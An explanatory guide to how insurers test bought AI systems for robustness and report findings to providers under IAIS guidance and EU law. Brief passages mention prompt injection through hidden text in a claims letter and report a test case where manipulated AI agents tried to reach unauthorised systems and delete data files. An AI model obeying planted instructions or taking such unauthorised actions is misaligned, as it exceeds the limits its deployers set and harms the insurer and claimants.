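# Reporting Robustness Findings to the Providers of Outsourced AI Systems

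## Outsourced AI and the recommendation to report findings

Many organisations use AI systems that another company, the provider, built and still controls. Insurers, for example, buy systems that set premiums, answer customers and sort claims. The buyer can test such a system by feeding it cases and checking the results, but usually cannot alter it. If a test reveals a serious weakness, the buyer can work around it for a while, but getting it fixed requires telling the provider. Reporting a robustness finding means giving the provider the test result in a form it can act on.

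Suppose an insurer buys a system that reads claimants' letters, extracts the facts and decides which claims a human handler should see first. It works well on clean scans, but when the insurer's testers try faint, crooked and badly photographed letters, it often misreads dates and amounts, which sends urgent claims to the back of the queue. The insurer can route poor scans to its own staff, but only the provider can retrain the model, because the insurer has neither the code nor the training data.

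The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), a voluntary body of supervisors and regulators from more than 200 jurisdictions, gave one sentence of guidance on this situation in paragraph 58 of its *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025). The association wrote that material findings about a third party's AI system "could be shared with the provider or developer" so that corrective measures follow promptly. The strength of this recommendation depends on what its terms mean and what kind of document it appears in.

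### The parties and the tests

The *deployer* is the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work and answers to customers and supervisors for the results. In the example it is the insurer. The *provider* is the company that supplies the system to the deployer, and the *developer* is the company that built the underlying model. One company may be both. Often, though, the provider has written its own software around a model from a large technology company, and the insurer has a contract with the provider and none with the developer. The developer is then an *nth party*, a supplier further up the chain on which the deployer's own provider relies. (The EU's AI Act gives "deployer" and "provider" narrower legal meanings. Here they carry the ordinary commercial sense.)

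The IAIS glossary defines *outsourcing* as an arrangement in which a service provider performs a process, service or activity that the insurer would otherwise perform itself. The provider may be an outside company or another company in the insurer's own group. An outsourced AI system is therefore one that another company builds or runs and that does work the deployer would otherwise do. A system bought to read claimants' letters clearly qualifies. Other purchases are less clear, and the IAIS asks insurers to assess in each case whether relying on someone else's AI amounts to outsourcing a critical service.

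The IAIS's *Resolution of public consultation comments on draft Application Paper* records that the International Actuarial Association asked for a clear definition of *robustness*. The final paper lists tests instead of defining the term. A workable definition is that a robust system keeps performing when its inputs, its working conditions or the surrounding data change, including when somebody is trying to make it fail. A *robustness assessment* is a set of tests for that property.

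Several of the tests on the IAIS list would have caught the problem with the letters. In sensitivity analysis, testers make small changes to an input and watch the output. For example, they gradually blur a clean letter and note when the extracted date changes. Data diversity testing checks performance across different kinds of material, such as typed letters, handwritten letters and phone photographs. Edge case testing looks for rare inputs that ordinary testing misses, and the IAIS suggests keeping a repository of them for later use. Out-of-sample testing uses cases with known outcomes that were not used in training, to check whether the model has merely fitted its training examples. A deployer that does not know what the training data contained can seldom be certain that an old case is new to the model, so its own recent letters are safer to use.

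Of the remaining tests, benchmarking compares the system with other models or with expected results, and stress testing puts it under extreme conditions, such as the surge in claims after a storm. Monitoring for *concept drift* looks for changes over time in the data it receives, and interoperability testing checks that it still works with the software around it after an update. The IAIS describes adversarial testing as giving the system invalid inputs. It treats deliberate attacks mainly under security, where its examples include prompt injection (malicious input meant to trigger an unintended output) and data poisoning. The sentence about telling the provider is in paragraph 58, in the robustness part of the paper, and the security part has no equivalent. A deployer that finds an attack works against a system it bought has at least as much reason to tell the provider as one that finds a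 robustness problem.

A deployer can do nearly all of this testing, which needs only inputs and outputs, but may be unable to repair the model. To address drift, the IAIS advises retraining and validating the model regularly, but a company that bought its model cannot retrain it. In the consultation, the insurer FWD Group said that many pre-trained models cannot be altered and that the paper should explain how to manage that limitation. The IAIS declined, saying that guidance on "how to" oversee such models would be too prescriptive.

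### Three ways of buying AI

Who can test and repair an AI system depends on what the deployer bought. The Global Federation of Insurance Associations (GFIA) distinguished three arrangements in its comment on the draft, in arguing that insurers cannot oversee every system they buy as closely as one of their own. GFIA wrote mainly about testing, but who can repair each part depends on who controls it.

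In the first arrangement, the insurer builds its own system around a foundation model, which is a large general-purpose model. For example, it might build a letter reader on a technology company's language model. GFIA thought an insurer can validate such a model only to a limited extent but can do some benchmarking, for instance by putting the same letters through several models and comparing the answers. The insurer controls everything it built around the model, so it can sharpen the images before they go in, rewrite its instructions to the model, or add a rule that rejects impossible dates. If these measures fail, only the developer can change the model itself. The developer will often also be the insurer's direct supplier, so the insurer will usually know where to send the report.

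In the second arrangement, a company buys a finished system that runs on a third party's model. GFIA gave the example of an underwriting algorithm, which helps decide whom to insure and at what price. The algorithm uses a large technology company's model through a software interface. GFIA argued that the insurer does not need access to that model, because it can test the whole system on a representative sample of historical cases, both to measure accuracy and to look for unlawful discrimination.

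This is a sensible test, and the deployer is well placed to run it because it holds past cases with known outcomes. But an overall accuracy figure can hide important weaknesses. Suppose an insurer tests the system on 1,000 past letters, 50 of which are poor scans. If the system makes errors on 2% of the clean letters and 40% of the poor scans, it gets 39 letters wrong, and its overall accuracy is about 96%. That looks respectable, so the insurer has to check the poor scans separately to see how often the system fails the people who sent them.

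Fixing an error in the second arrangement involves both the provider and the model's developer. The provider can change its own software, its instructions to the model, or its choice of model. Only the developer can change the model itself, and the insurer may have no way of reaching the developer except through the provider. The Geneva Association, an international insurance body, said in its own comment to the IAIS that vendors of such "middleware" often use several foundation models, partly to improve performance and partly to avoid depending on one. An insurer may therefore not know which model produced the error it found.

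GFIA's third arrangement is a software service in which AI plays a small part. GFIA gave the example of a contract management system for an insurer's procurement team, with a generative AI feature for searching contracts. It doubted that evaluating the feature would have much regulatory value, and worried that insurers would have to list it, assess its risks and perhaps validate it anyway. The insurer can still run a simple test by searching for clauses it knows are in the contracts. Any repair is up to the provider, though the insurer may be able to switch the feature off and keep the rest of the service.

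Whether GFIA is right about this arrangement depends more on how the AI component is used than on its size. The IAIS likewise regards document retrieval as less risky than a system that determines what policyholders receive for their claims. If the search misses a clause in a stationery contract, the insurer loses some money, but if claims staff use the same kind of search to check what a policy covers, a missed clause can lead them to reject a valid claim.

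GFIA also mentioned cases where the insurer doesn't buy an AI system, but a supplier uses AI in its own operations and delivers an ordinary service. GFIA said that only the supplier decides to use the AI and controls it in such cases. The insurer can check the quality of the work it receives, but it may not know that an AI system produced any mistakes it finds. The IAIS made no edits in response to these distinctions. It answered that insurers remain responsible when third parties are involved, and that the final paper deals with proportionality elsewhere.

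### From the draft to paragraph 58

The idea of reporting findings to the provider came late. The IAIS's *Draft Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2024), open for comment from 18 November 2024 to 17 February 2025, already included the list of robustness tests. It also advised senior management to set up procedures for "implementing corrective actions promptly". But its robustness paragraphs did not explain how a model could be corrected when the insurer did not control it, and its paragraphs on third-party oversight did not mention nth parties.

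The IAIS published the final version on 2 July 2025, after updating it in response to the consultation. The section on third-party oversight now includes nth parties. ForHumanity, a non-profit group that works on AI audits, had pointed out that "third party" should cover the whole supply chain and not just the immediate contract, and the IAIS cited the new references in its reply. The sentence on sharing findings cannot be traced to a comment in the same way. Three organisations commented on the robustness paragraphs: ForHumanity on ethical oversight and drift, the US National Association of Insurance Commissioners on synthetic data, and the Institute of International Finance on tone. None of them asked for the sentence on sharing findings, and the IAIS did not mention it in its replies to them.

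The IAIS's standards, the Insurance Core Principles, apply to insurance supervision in every jurisdiction. Application Papers help supervisors put those principles into practice through advice, illustrations, recommendations and examples of good practice, but they contain no new requirements. An insurer that keeps a finding to itself therefore does not breach paragraph 58, although a contract, a national rule or one of the core principles may still oblige it to act. The IAIS wrote this Application Paper for supervisors, insurers and intermediaries such as brokers, not for providers, so the recommendation does not oblige providers to accept a report, answer it or fix anything.

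The wording is soft even for guidance because of objections raised in the consultation. The Institute of International Finance (IIF), which represents about 400 financial institutions, objected to the whole draft because it thought the IAIS was in effect creating requirements. It counted 17 uses of "insurers should" across the paper and nine uses of "should" in the two robustness paragraphs. The IIF argued that supervisors might treat such advice as binding, and that insurers might feel obliged to follow it or to document why they had not. It wanted the robustness paragraphs to be plainly "facilitative".

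The IAIS agreed to soften the wording, and in the final text it replaced seven of the nine uses of "should" with "could" or "may wish to". For example, insurers "may wish to" assess the performance of their AI systems regularly, and robustness testing "could be" an ongoing process. The IAIS kept the other two and added a third, in the statement that the rigour and frequency of testing "should" reflect the system's potential impact. It added the sentence on sharing findings to a passage it had just softened, and that sentence uses "could", like those around it. The IAIS most likely matched the tone of the passage and did not separately decide that telling the provider matters less than other steps. It gave no reasons, so this remains an inference.

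The choice of verb has a meaning in IAIS drafting. When Japan's general insurers asked the IAIS to replace "should" with "desirable" in the section on third parties, it replied that "should" marks a recommendation for supervisory practice. By that convention, paragraph 58 is weaker than a recommendation and closer to a suggestion, although it is a recommendation in the everyday sense.

The IAIS kept the word "should" in the third-party section, and told the IIF that it had checked each use there against the core principles and found it aligned. Under that section, insurers "should" involve third parties and nth parties, as relevant, in assessing the limitations and risks of AI systems they buy. It is hard to see how an insurer could do that while withholding a serious test result from the company concerned. Together, this passage and paragraph 58 make a better case for reporting than paragraph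 58 does alone.

The IIF's worry that guidance will become a requirement in practice is also partly justified. The IAIS suggests that supervisors keep banks of standard questions to ask insurers, and a supervisor could easily include one on whether the insurer tells its providers about material findings. An insurer asked this every year would have good reason to prepare an answer, even if the guidance only recommends reporting.

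Reporting a finding also benefits other buyers. The IAIS notes that insurers often get AI systems from a small number of providers, and worries that an outage or cyber attack at one provider could affect many insurers at once. A weakness in a shared model can also affect many insurers. If the provider corrects the version that all its customers use, one insurer's report about badly scanned letters helps claimants at companies that never ran the test.

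The IAIS did not define a material finding, although it suggested that insurers could decide, before seeing the results, what outcomes they expect. It set no time limit for the report or the correction beyond "promptly". It also did not specify which one the deployer should tell when the provider and the developer are different companies.

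## Deciding whether a test result is material and where the fault lies

A deployer that has found a weakness needs to know whether it is serious enough to act on and which part of the system causes it. A failed test alone can't establish either, because every system makes some errors and several parts may handle the same input. A claims letter, for example, may pass through the insurer's scanner, the provider's software and a developer's model before anyone sees a result. The deployer usually has to work out both by testing inputs and studying the outputs.

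### What a deployer can test from outside

All nine robustness tests in paragraph 57 of the IAIS paper work to some degree from outside, but each leaves questions that only the provider or developer can answer.

| Test | What the deployer can do from outside | What it cannot find out that way |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-sample testing | Submit recent letters with known outcomes | Whether older letters were in the training data |
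| Benchmarking | Put the same letters through another system, or give them to staff | Why the results differ |
| Sensitivity analysis | Blur or rotate a letter in steps and note when the answer changes | How the model treats letters unlike those tested |
| Adversarial testing | Submit blank pages, wrong file types or impossible dates | Which attacks someone with a copy of the model could devise |
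| Stress testing | Send a storm's worth of letters at once, with the provider's consent | How much spare capacity the provider has |
| Data diversity testing | Compare handwriting, typed text and phone photographs | Whether the training data lacked one of them |
| Edge case testing | Keep a collection of rare letters and resubmit it | Whether the provider already knows of the same failures |
| Concept drift monitoring | Track accuracy and the mix of letters each month | What the provider changed in the meantime |
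| Interoperability testing | Check the links to claims software after each update | Changes between the provider and its own suppliers |

Drift is easy to misread because it can have two causes. If accuracy falls in March, the letters may have changed, or the provider may have updated the model without telling its customers. The insurer can tell which happened by resubmitting a fixed set of letters every month. If the answers on the fixed set get worse, the system has probably changed. If they stay the same and only the answers on new letters get worse, the letters have probably changed.

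Sensitivity analysis works best when the tester's changes don't change the correct answer. The non-binding robustness guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), gives the example of a system that detects false complaints. The tester takes equal numbers of true and false complaints, makes new versions by randomly changing 5% of the words, and checks whether the classification changes. This needs no access to the model, but a random change can alter what a complaint means, and then a different answer may be correct. Blurring a scan avoids this problem because it makes the date of an accident harder to read without changing it.

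AESIA also warns that such results are local, meaning they hold only for the samples tested. A guarantee for every valid input usually requires mathematical analysis of the model itself, which deployers can rarely do.

Testers can learn more from benchmarking when they have inside knowledge of the model. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, described one case in its June 2026 consultation text on sound practices for AI. A large bank compared a new machine-learning model for its trading business with the non-AI model it already used. The new model did not consistently perform better, and its training data did not represent the data it would process in use, so the bank kept the old model. The bank had developed the new model and could examine its training data. A deployer testing a bought system could have made the same comparison but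 might never have learned that the training data was unrepresentative.

The FSB published its final report on 15 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), regular testing and monitoring is one of the report's 12 voluntary practices.

### Setting the threshold first

The FSB consultation text adds detail to the IAIS's suggestion of deciding on expected outcomes in advance. It describes institutions setting thresholds, ideally before the system generates any output, to distinguish results that are acceptable, that need investigation, or that indicate a significant problem.

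Setting the standard before seeing the result matters because people who already know the result can usually find a standard that supports the conclusion they want. Suppose accuracy falls from 94% on clean letters to 89% on bad scans. A manager who wants to keep the system can correctly say that it retains about 95% of its accuracy, while one who wants to replace it can correctly say that the error rate has nearly doubled, from 6% to 11%.

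Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, explain that machine-learning researchers often measure robustness as the gap between a model's accuracy on unaltered and altered data. They add that a model may look more robust under one accuracy measure than another. Researchers who study fairness in AI call picking the flattering measure "fairness hacking".

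Running more tests makes a false alarm more likely. If an insurer runs 20 independent tests on a system with nothing wrong with it, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. The insurer should therefore write down beforehand which results it will base its decision on, and treat any other finding as a reason for another test.

AESIA divides robustness assessment into six steps: set the requirements and measures, plan the experiments, run them, analyse the results, interpret them and decide. If the system falls short, the tester returns to an earlier step. AESIA wrote these steps mainly for providers, who can change the system between rounds. A deployer that changes only the measure or the threshold does not make the system more robust.

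Thresholds are harder to set for a generative system that drafts replies to claimants than for a classifier, because many different replies may be acceptable. The FSB suggests using subject-matter experts as evaluators when no verified answer exists. An insurer can still set the marking rules in advance, for example by treating any draft that misstates the policy's cover as a failure.

### Why one run may not be enough

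Many generative systems answer the same question differently each time, often because they select words partly at random. The FSB treats this variation as an issue of stability, an aspect of performance separate from accuracy.

Suppose a system classifies a borderline letter correctly in 80% of runs. Two runs on the same letter will disagree 32% of the time (0.8 × 0.2, doubled because either run may be the wrong one). If 100 such letters were run twice unaltered, about 32 would get a different result the second time, roughly 16 in each direction. A tester who ran the clean letters once and the blurred letters once could easily blame the blurring for changes like these.

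The tester should run every version of each letter several times, and compare the runs on each clean letter to see how much the answers vary when the text stays the same. The tester then has to combine the runs in a way that matches real use. If the system will read each letter once, the fair measure is the average share of correct answers. For a letter the system gets right 80% of the time, a majority vote over five runs would raise that figure to 94% and make the system look better than it is.

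Repeated runs on the same letters do not replace testing more letters. A system that misreads a faint date once will often misread it again, so five runs on 1,000 letters are still evidence about only 1,000 letters.

### A worked example

This example and its figures are invented. An insurer uses a bought system to classify claims letters as urgent or routine, and about 24,000 badly scanned letters arrive each year. For its test, the insurer takes 1,000 letters, has two claims handlers agree on the right class for each, and prepares a clean copy and a badly scanned copy of every letter. Before the test, it decides that more than 500 extra errors a year would be material, because its handlers can catch only about two per working day without delaying other claims. Repeated runs on the same copy give the same answer, so each copy's result is either right or wrong.

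The system correctly classifies 940 of the clean copies and 890 of the bad scans. Because the insurer used the same letters in both tests, it can also compare the two results for each letter.

| | Bad scan right | Bad scan wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean copy right** | 870 | 70 | 940 |
| **Clean copy wrong** | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| **Total** | 890 | 110 | 1,000 |

Only the 90 letters whose result changed are evidence of whether scanning makes a difference, because the system got the other 910 either right both times (870) or wrong both times (40). McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results like these, checks whether the changes go in one direction more often than chance would plausibly explain.

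If scan quality had no effect, each of the 90 letters would be as likely to become right as to become wrong, like the toss of a coin. The insurer would expect about 45 to become wrong, with a standard deviation of √(90 × ½ × ½), or 4.74. The actual number was 70, which is 25 more than expected, or 5.27 standard deviations. Squaring 5.27 gives McNemar's statistic, which has a shorter formula:

(70 − 20)² / (70 + 20) = 50² / 90 = 27.8

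Chance alone would push the statistic above 3.84 about 5% of the time. It would produce a value of 27.8 or more less than once in a million tests, so the bad scans almost certainly cause errors.

A high value does not mean that the effect is large enough to matter, so the insurer also needs to know its size. Accuracy fell by 50 letters in 1,000, or 5.0 percentage points. The standard error is √(90 − 50²/1,000) / 1,000, or about 0.94 points. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a margin of 1.8 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 3.2 to 6.8 points. Testing the same letters twice makes the estimate more precise without any extra reading. If the insurer had tested 1,000 clean letters and bad scans of 1,000 different letters, with the same accuracy figures, the margin would have been about 2.4 points.

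A loss of 5.0 points on 24,000 letters means about 1,200 extra errors a year, with a range from 760 to 1,640. Even the low end is above 500, so the finding is material under the insurer's rule.

If the range had included 500, the insurer could have tested more letters; four times as many would roughly halve the margin of error. It might instead agree beforehand, for errors it could not undo, to act whenever the top of the range passes the threshold, so that claimants do not suffer for its uncertainty.

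At the rates in the test, bad scanning would turn about 1,680 correct answers into errors each year and about 480 errors into correct answers, a net increase of about 1,200 errors. The insurer needs the net figure to estimate its extra workload, but 1,680 is the better estimate of how many letters bad scanning causes the system to misclassify.

The interval accounts only for chance in which letters the insurer picked, not for unrealistic test material. If the testers blurred clean files but real claimants send photographs with shadows and folds, the true loss could lie well outside the interval. A batch of real bad scans, with outcomes checked by staff, would help show whether the artificial ones are a fair substitute.

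### When small effects matter and large ones do not

The insurer's threshold counted errors, but errors differ in their consequences. The IAIS offers criteria for rating the risk of an AI system that also work well for a single finding. They include how many customers the system could harm, how vulnerable those customers are, how easily someone can reverse the outcome, and how much a failure would harm the insurer financially and legally. The IAIS says these criteria are not a checklist, and it gives them no weights.

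A large and statistically certain effect can be immaterial. Suppose a company tests a system that files supplier invoices on 20,000 documents. Poor scans make 900 correct answers wrong and 500 wrong answers right. McNemar's statistic is 400²/1,400, or 114, about four times the value for the claims letters. Accuracy falls by 2 percentage points, which means 600 more misfiled documents a year if the company receives 30,000 poorly scanned invoices. If a clerk can move each one in a minute and no payment is late, correcting them takes ten hours a year. The company has little reason to treat the finding as material, because no customer is affected and the errors are easy to reverse.

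Suppose a health insurer tests 1,000 letters, and poor scanning turns four right answers wrong and one wrong answer right. McNemar's statistic is 3²/5, or 1.8, well within the range of chance. An exact calculation is better than the formula with so few changes, but it leads to the same conclusion. The test gives no good evidence that poor scans reduce accuracy on average. But suppose two of the four letters asked the insurer to approve urgent surgery, and the system sent both to the back of the queue. The insurer should not wait for a larger sample, because it needs statistics only to show that a fault happens often, and one good example is enough to show that it can happen. It should resubmit those two letters, and if they fail again, it has a repeatable fault that could cause irreversible harm.

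DIGIT describes a case from the FSB's final report in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions in other software) proved open to manipulation during tests at a large life insurance company. The agents tried to access unauthorised systems, and one tried to delete data files. A single attempted deletion justifies action, whatever the average failure rate.

A test with no serious failures is weaker evidence than it looks. If none of 1,000 letters fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. At 24,000 letters a year, that would mean up to about 72 failures a year. For irreversible mistakes, the insurer may want far more tests of the relevant letters, or a person to read them all.

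The FSB consultation text uses "material" in a different sense, to describe how important a use of AI is to an institution's viability, critical operations and main legal obligations. It uses "risk" to describe the potential of that use to do harm. The FSB notes that an agent with a minor task can still be dangerous if it can reach sensitive data. A deployer can therefore make a material finding about a system that is not material in the FSB's sense, and should not limit its attention to the systems at the top of its inventory.

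In the claims-letter example, the criteria support the insurer's threshold. The weakness affects many people, and some of them may have sent phone photographs because they had lost their homes and had no better option. Moving a misplaced letter back to the front of the queue cannot undo the weeks that a family spent without emergency accommodation. If national law sets deadlines for handling claims, late payments may also put the insurer in breach, which could justify action at fewer than 500 errors.

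### Finding the part that causes the errors

Nolte and colleagues note that an AI system can include databases, user interfaces and software that processes inputs and outputs, as well as a model. Based on the wording of the EU's AI Act, they argue that testers must assess each component individually and then combine the results to judge the whole system. They add that the components can depend on each other, which makes faults harder to trace.

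A deployer can often narrow down the cause by changing only one part and repeating the test. Suppose the insurer in the example has added its own document retrieval, which looks up the claimant's policy and earlier letters and sends them to the provider's system with the new letter. The old documents might be causing errors when the new letter is hard to read. The insurer switches retrieval off and runs the same 1,000 pairs again. The loss falls from 5.0 points to 4.6.

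Retrieval is therefore not the main cause. It may contribute 0.4 points, but that is a net difference of four letters in 1,000 and could easily be chance. The insurer has reason to look for other causes before rebuilding its retrieval software.

Next the insurer turns retrieval back on and asks the provider for access to the previous version of the model. On that version, the loss from bad scanning is only 0.9 points. Most of the loss appears only with the new version, which strongly suggests that something in the update made the system worse at handling bad scans. To put a margin on the 4.1-point difference, the insurer would calculate the effect of scanning on each letter under both versions and compare them letter by letter. Checking whether two separate intervals overlap would lose the advantage of testing both versions on the same letters.

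The result does not prove that the model is at fault. Providers often change several things in one release, such as the instructions to the model or the way the software shrinks an image before the model reads it, and the insurer sees only a version number. If the provider switched to a new model, that model's developer may have caused the problem, but the insurer cannot tell that from outside either.

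A smaller loss does not make the old version better overall, either. A system that classified 850 clean copies and 841 bad scans correctly would also lose only 0.9 points, but it would be worse on both kinds of letter than the new version, which classified 940 and 890 correctly. The insurer has to compare the accuracy figures themselves before asking for the old version back.

The insurer's own equipment may also contribute to the problem in a way that neither test revealed. For example, its scanning software might compress images heavily, which the old version handled but the new one does not. The insurer could then fix the problem by compressing less, or the provider could fix it by making the new version less sensitive to compression. Changing one part at a time can miss combinations like this, so when two parts are suspect, the insurer should test all four combinations of old and new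 settings if it can.

With little effort, the insurer could also have someone type out the 70 misclassified letters and submit the text. If the system then classifies nearly all of them correctly, the fault is in how it reads the images. If it still gets them wrong, the fault is probably elsewhere, such as in how it handles typed text. Including this result in the report would give the provider a better place to start.

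These comparisons depend on access that the provider controls. The FSB warns that returning to an earlier version can be difficult or impossible with some AI systems. A deployer that waits until something goes wrong may no longer have the old version, so it helps to run a standard set of letters through every version while it is available and keep the answers. AESIA says that providers should give deployers ways to observe and report declining performance so that providers can reproduce the problem.

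None of this settles who is responsible for the errors. Even when the fault lies in the provider's software, the insurer still owes the claimant a timely decision.

### Accident or attack

The cause of a failure also affects who should handle it. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Paragraph 4 covers robustness and requires resilience against errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Paragraph 5 covers cybersecurity and requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to alter the system's use, outputs or performance. Nolte and colleagues read this as a distinction between unintentional and deliberate causes.

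Machine-learning researchers use the word "robustness" for resistance to both accidental errors and deliberate attacks. Adversarial robustness, which is resistance to inputs designed to fool a model, falls mostly under cybersecurity in the Act. The term "adversarial testing" on the IAIS list is just as ambiguous, because an invalid input could come from a careless claimant or a criminal. A reader therefore can't tell from "failed adversarial testing" alone whether the problem is one of robustness or cybersecurity.

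If a badly scanned letter confuses the system, the finding should go to the people who maintain the system's accuracy. But when a letter contains hidden text instructing the model to mark the claim as urgent, a security team should handle it, and will want to limit who learns of the method before a fix exists.

The same weakness can be both an ordinary fault and a security problem. If faint dates make the system misread the date of an accident, a fraudster could fade a date on purpose to make a claim fall within the period of cover. Even though the insurer found the weakness through ordinary testing, it should ask whether anyone could profit from causing the error and, if so, involve security staff.

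Article 15 sets no numerical limit on errors. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to faults but only "resilient" to attacks, and Nolte and colleagues suggest the wording is stricter on faults because providers have more control over them. They add that the required level still depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, and that the Act allows some remaining risk. A loss of 5 points on bad scans would not automatically breach Article 15.

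Article 15 would probably not apply to the letter reader anyway, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but does not mention sorting claims letters. Where the article does apply, the provider must meet it. The provider, as the Act defines the term, is usually the company that develops the system or puts its name on it.

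## What the deployer is responsible for

An insurer that buys a system to sort claims is still responsible for how they are sorted. A claimant whose urgent letter went to the back of the queue has a policy with the insurer and usually no contract with the provider, so the insurer has to act on a material finding. Whether it must also tell the provider or a supervisor depends on where it operates and what the system does. Much of what regulators have published on this is guidance.

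### The rule on outsourcing

Under Insurance Core Principle 8.8, insurance supervisors require an insurer to be at least as accountable for a material activity it outsources, and to oversee it at least as closely, as if the insurer did the work itself.

The IAIS paper applies the principle to AI in three places. Paragraph 48 makes the board and senior management collectively responsible for overseeing third parties and any nth parties behind them. Under paragraph 49, supervisors should expect the same level of oversight as if the insurer had developed the AI system itself. Paragraph 63, in the part on security, repeats that insurers remain responsible when third parties are involved.

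The International Association of Insurance Supervisors addresses its Core Principles to supervisors, so an insurer's binding duty comes from national or EU law. Under Article 49 of Solvency II, the main EU directive on insurance supervision, insurers that outsource remain fully responsible for their obligations under the directive. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to EU financial firms since January 2025, has a similar rule for IT services bought from outside providers. An EU insurer that pays a claim late therefore cannot use the provider's model as an excuse.

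An insurer can be accountable for a system it knows nothing about, because accountability only means answering for the results. But oversight means knowing how well the system works and being able to step in, which depends partly on what the provider allows. Most of the argument during the IAIS consultation was about oversight.

### Can an insurer oversee a bought system as closely as its own?

The Institute of International Finance told the IAIS that equal oversight was unrealistic given how the market works. GFIA, which had distinguished the three ways of buying AI, asked for oversight in proportion to the arrangement. The European Financial Congress, a Polish body, feared in the IAIS's consultation record that the paper would burden insurers too heavily while overlooking the accountability of technology firms. It wanted the IAIS to take account of the legal duties those firms already have.

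The objection has a factual basis. An insurer can inspect and change its own model but not a large technology company's, and a small insurer has little bargaining power to demand more. American bank regulators have described a similar problem with core providers, the companies that run banks' main account systems. According to *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026), they found that these firms sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt their checks. The regulators proposed to supervise core providers more closely. Their statement concerned core systems in general, but a supplier has even more to keep private when the system includes an AI model.

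The IAIS kept the rule but tried to narrow its scope. According to its consultation summary, the oversight expectations in Principle 8.8 apply when using a third party's AI amounts to outsourcing a critical service. The IAIS added that insurers should obtain adequate information and reassurance from providers while respecting their intellectual property. It also strengthened the paper's treatment of proportionality.

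This reply does not quite match paragraph 49, which has no exception for minor services. Read literally, the paragraph would require an insurer to oversee the AI search feature in its procurement software as closely as a model it had built. The paragraph is better read as exempting minor services, because Application Papers cannot add requirements to the Core Principles and Principle 8.8 covers only material activities. GFIA therefore got much of what it wanted for minor tools, though an insurer still has to judge which tools are minor.

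For a system that does matter, "the same level of oversight" requires different methods because, as the IAIS acknowledges, limited access to a bought system's code, infrastructure and training data can weaken human oversight. The IAIS advises insurers to consider backup systems, controls on inputs and outputs, and "kill switches" that stop the system under conditions set in advance. It also advises judging these measures together, so that strong human oversight can make up for a model that nobody can fully explain. On this view, an insurer still needs as much confidence in a bought system's results as it would want in those of its own system.

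If the insurer's own engineers had built the letter reader that lost 5 percentage points of accuracy on bad scans, managers would tell them about the result, ask when they could fix it, and send poor scans to staff in the meantime. The insurer can do the same with a bought system, except that it has to write to another company. If it said nothing, it would be overseeing the bought system less closely than one it had built itself. Principle 8.8 thus supports reporting more strongly than the "could" in paragraph 58 suggests, at least for material activities.

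None of this helps an insurer whose provider refuses to share information that no other check can replace. Unless better contract terms or extra safeguards can solve the problem, the insurer has to use the system for less important work or stop using it. That is a good reason not to buy such a system for important decisions, but it does not justify lowering the standards that protect claimants. The objection is hardest to answer when only two or three companies sell what the insurer needs and all of them refuse to share the information.

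### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act turns some of these responsibilities into specific duties, but only for high-risk systems. Annex III lists the relevant uses, such as pricing life and health insurance for individuals. The Act defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, other than for personal purposes. An insurer that puts its own name on a high-risk system it bought, or substantially modifies it, can become the provider under the Act and take on the provider's duties.

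These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the uses in Annex III, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, moved it to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the main duties of providers and deployers, including Articles 20 and 26. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, but the duties discussed here concern high-risk systems, so in practice they are delayed too. Systems on the market before the new date fall under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so an insurer could still be using an exempt pricing system in 2029.

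Article 26(5) sets out what the deployer must do, in three stages of increasing seriousness.

1. The deployer monitors the system on the basis of the provider's instructions for use and, where relevant, informs the provider. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and names deployers as a possible source.

2. If the deployer has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. It must also suspend use of the system.

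3. If the deployer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, it takes over the reporting duty in Article 73.

At the second stage, nobody needs to have suffered harm. The words "reason to consider" and "may" mean a good test can be enough. But the Act borrows its definition of risk from EU product law, which requires potential harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose, so occasional mistakes alone do not meet it.

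A finding can therefore be material to the insurer's business without being a risk under Article 26(5). If a pricing system undercharges a group of healthy applicants by 20%, the insurer could lose millions, so the finding is clearly material. But if the error does not threaten anyone's health, safety or rights, the duty to suspend does not apply. The insurer might still have to inform the provider under the first stage, and would want to anyway. Conversely, an error can endanger a customer's rights without costing the insurer anything.

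The Act defines the third stage, a serious incident, more narrowly still. It is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

### The special rule for financial institutions

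Financial institutions such as banks and insurers already have to follow detailed internal governance rules under EU financial services law. Under Article 26(5) of the AI Act, an institution that complies with the relevant rules also fulfils its monitoring obligation, so it does not need a second monitoring system.

The special rule mentions only the monitoring obligation, although the duties to inform and suspend are in the same part of the article. The wording gives little support to the argument that the exemption covers those duties too, because telling an authority about a danger is different from monitoring for one. Until a court or regulator decides otherwise, an insurer would be unwise to rely on the broader reading.

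When a financial institution's use of a high-risk system is directly connected with a regulated financial service, the market surveillance authority is normally the national financial supervisor. A health insurer may therefore send its notice about a pricing system to the body that already supervises it.

Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to consider that its system does not comply with the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. The provider must also inform the distributors and, where applicable, the deployers, so one insurer's finding can reach other insurers. If the system presents a risk, the provider must investigate the causes with the deployer that reported it and inform the authorities.

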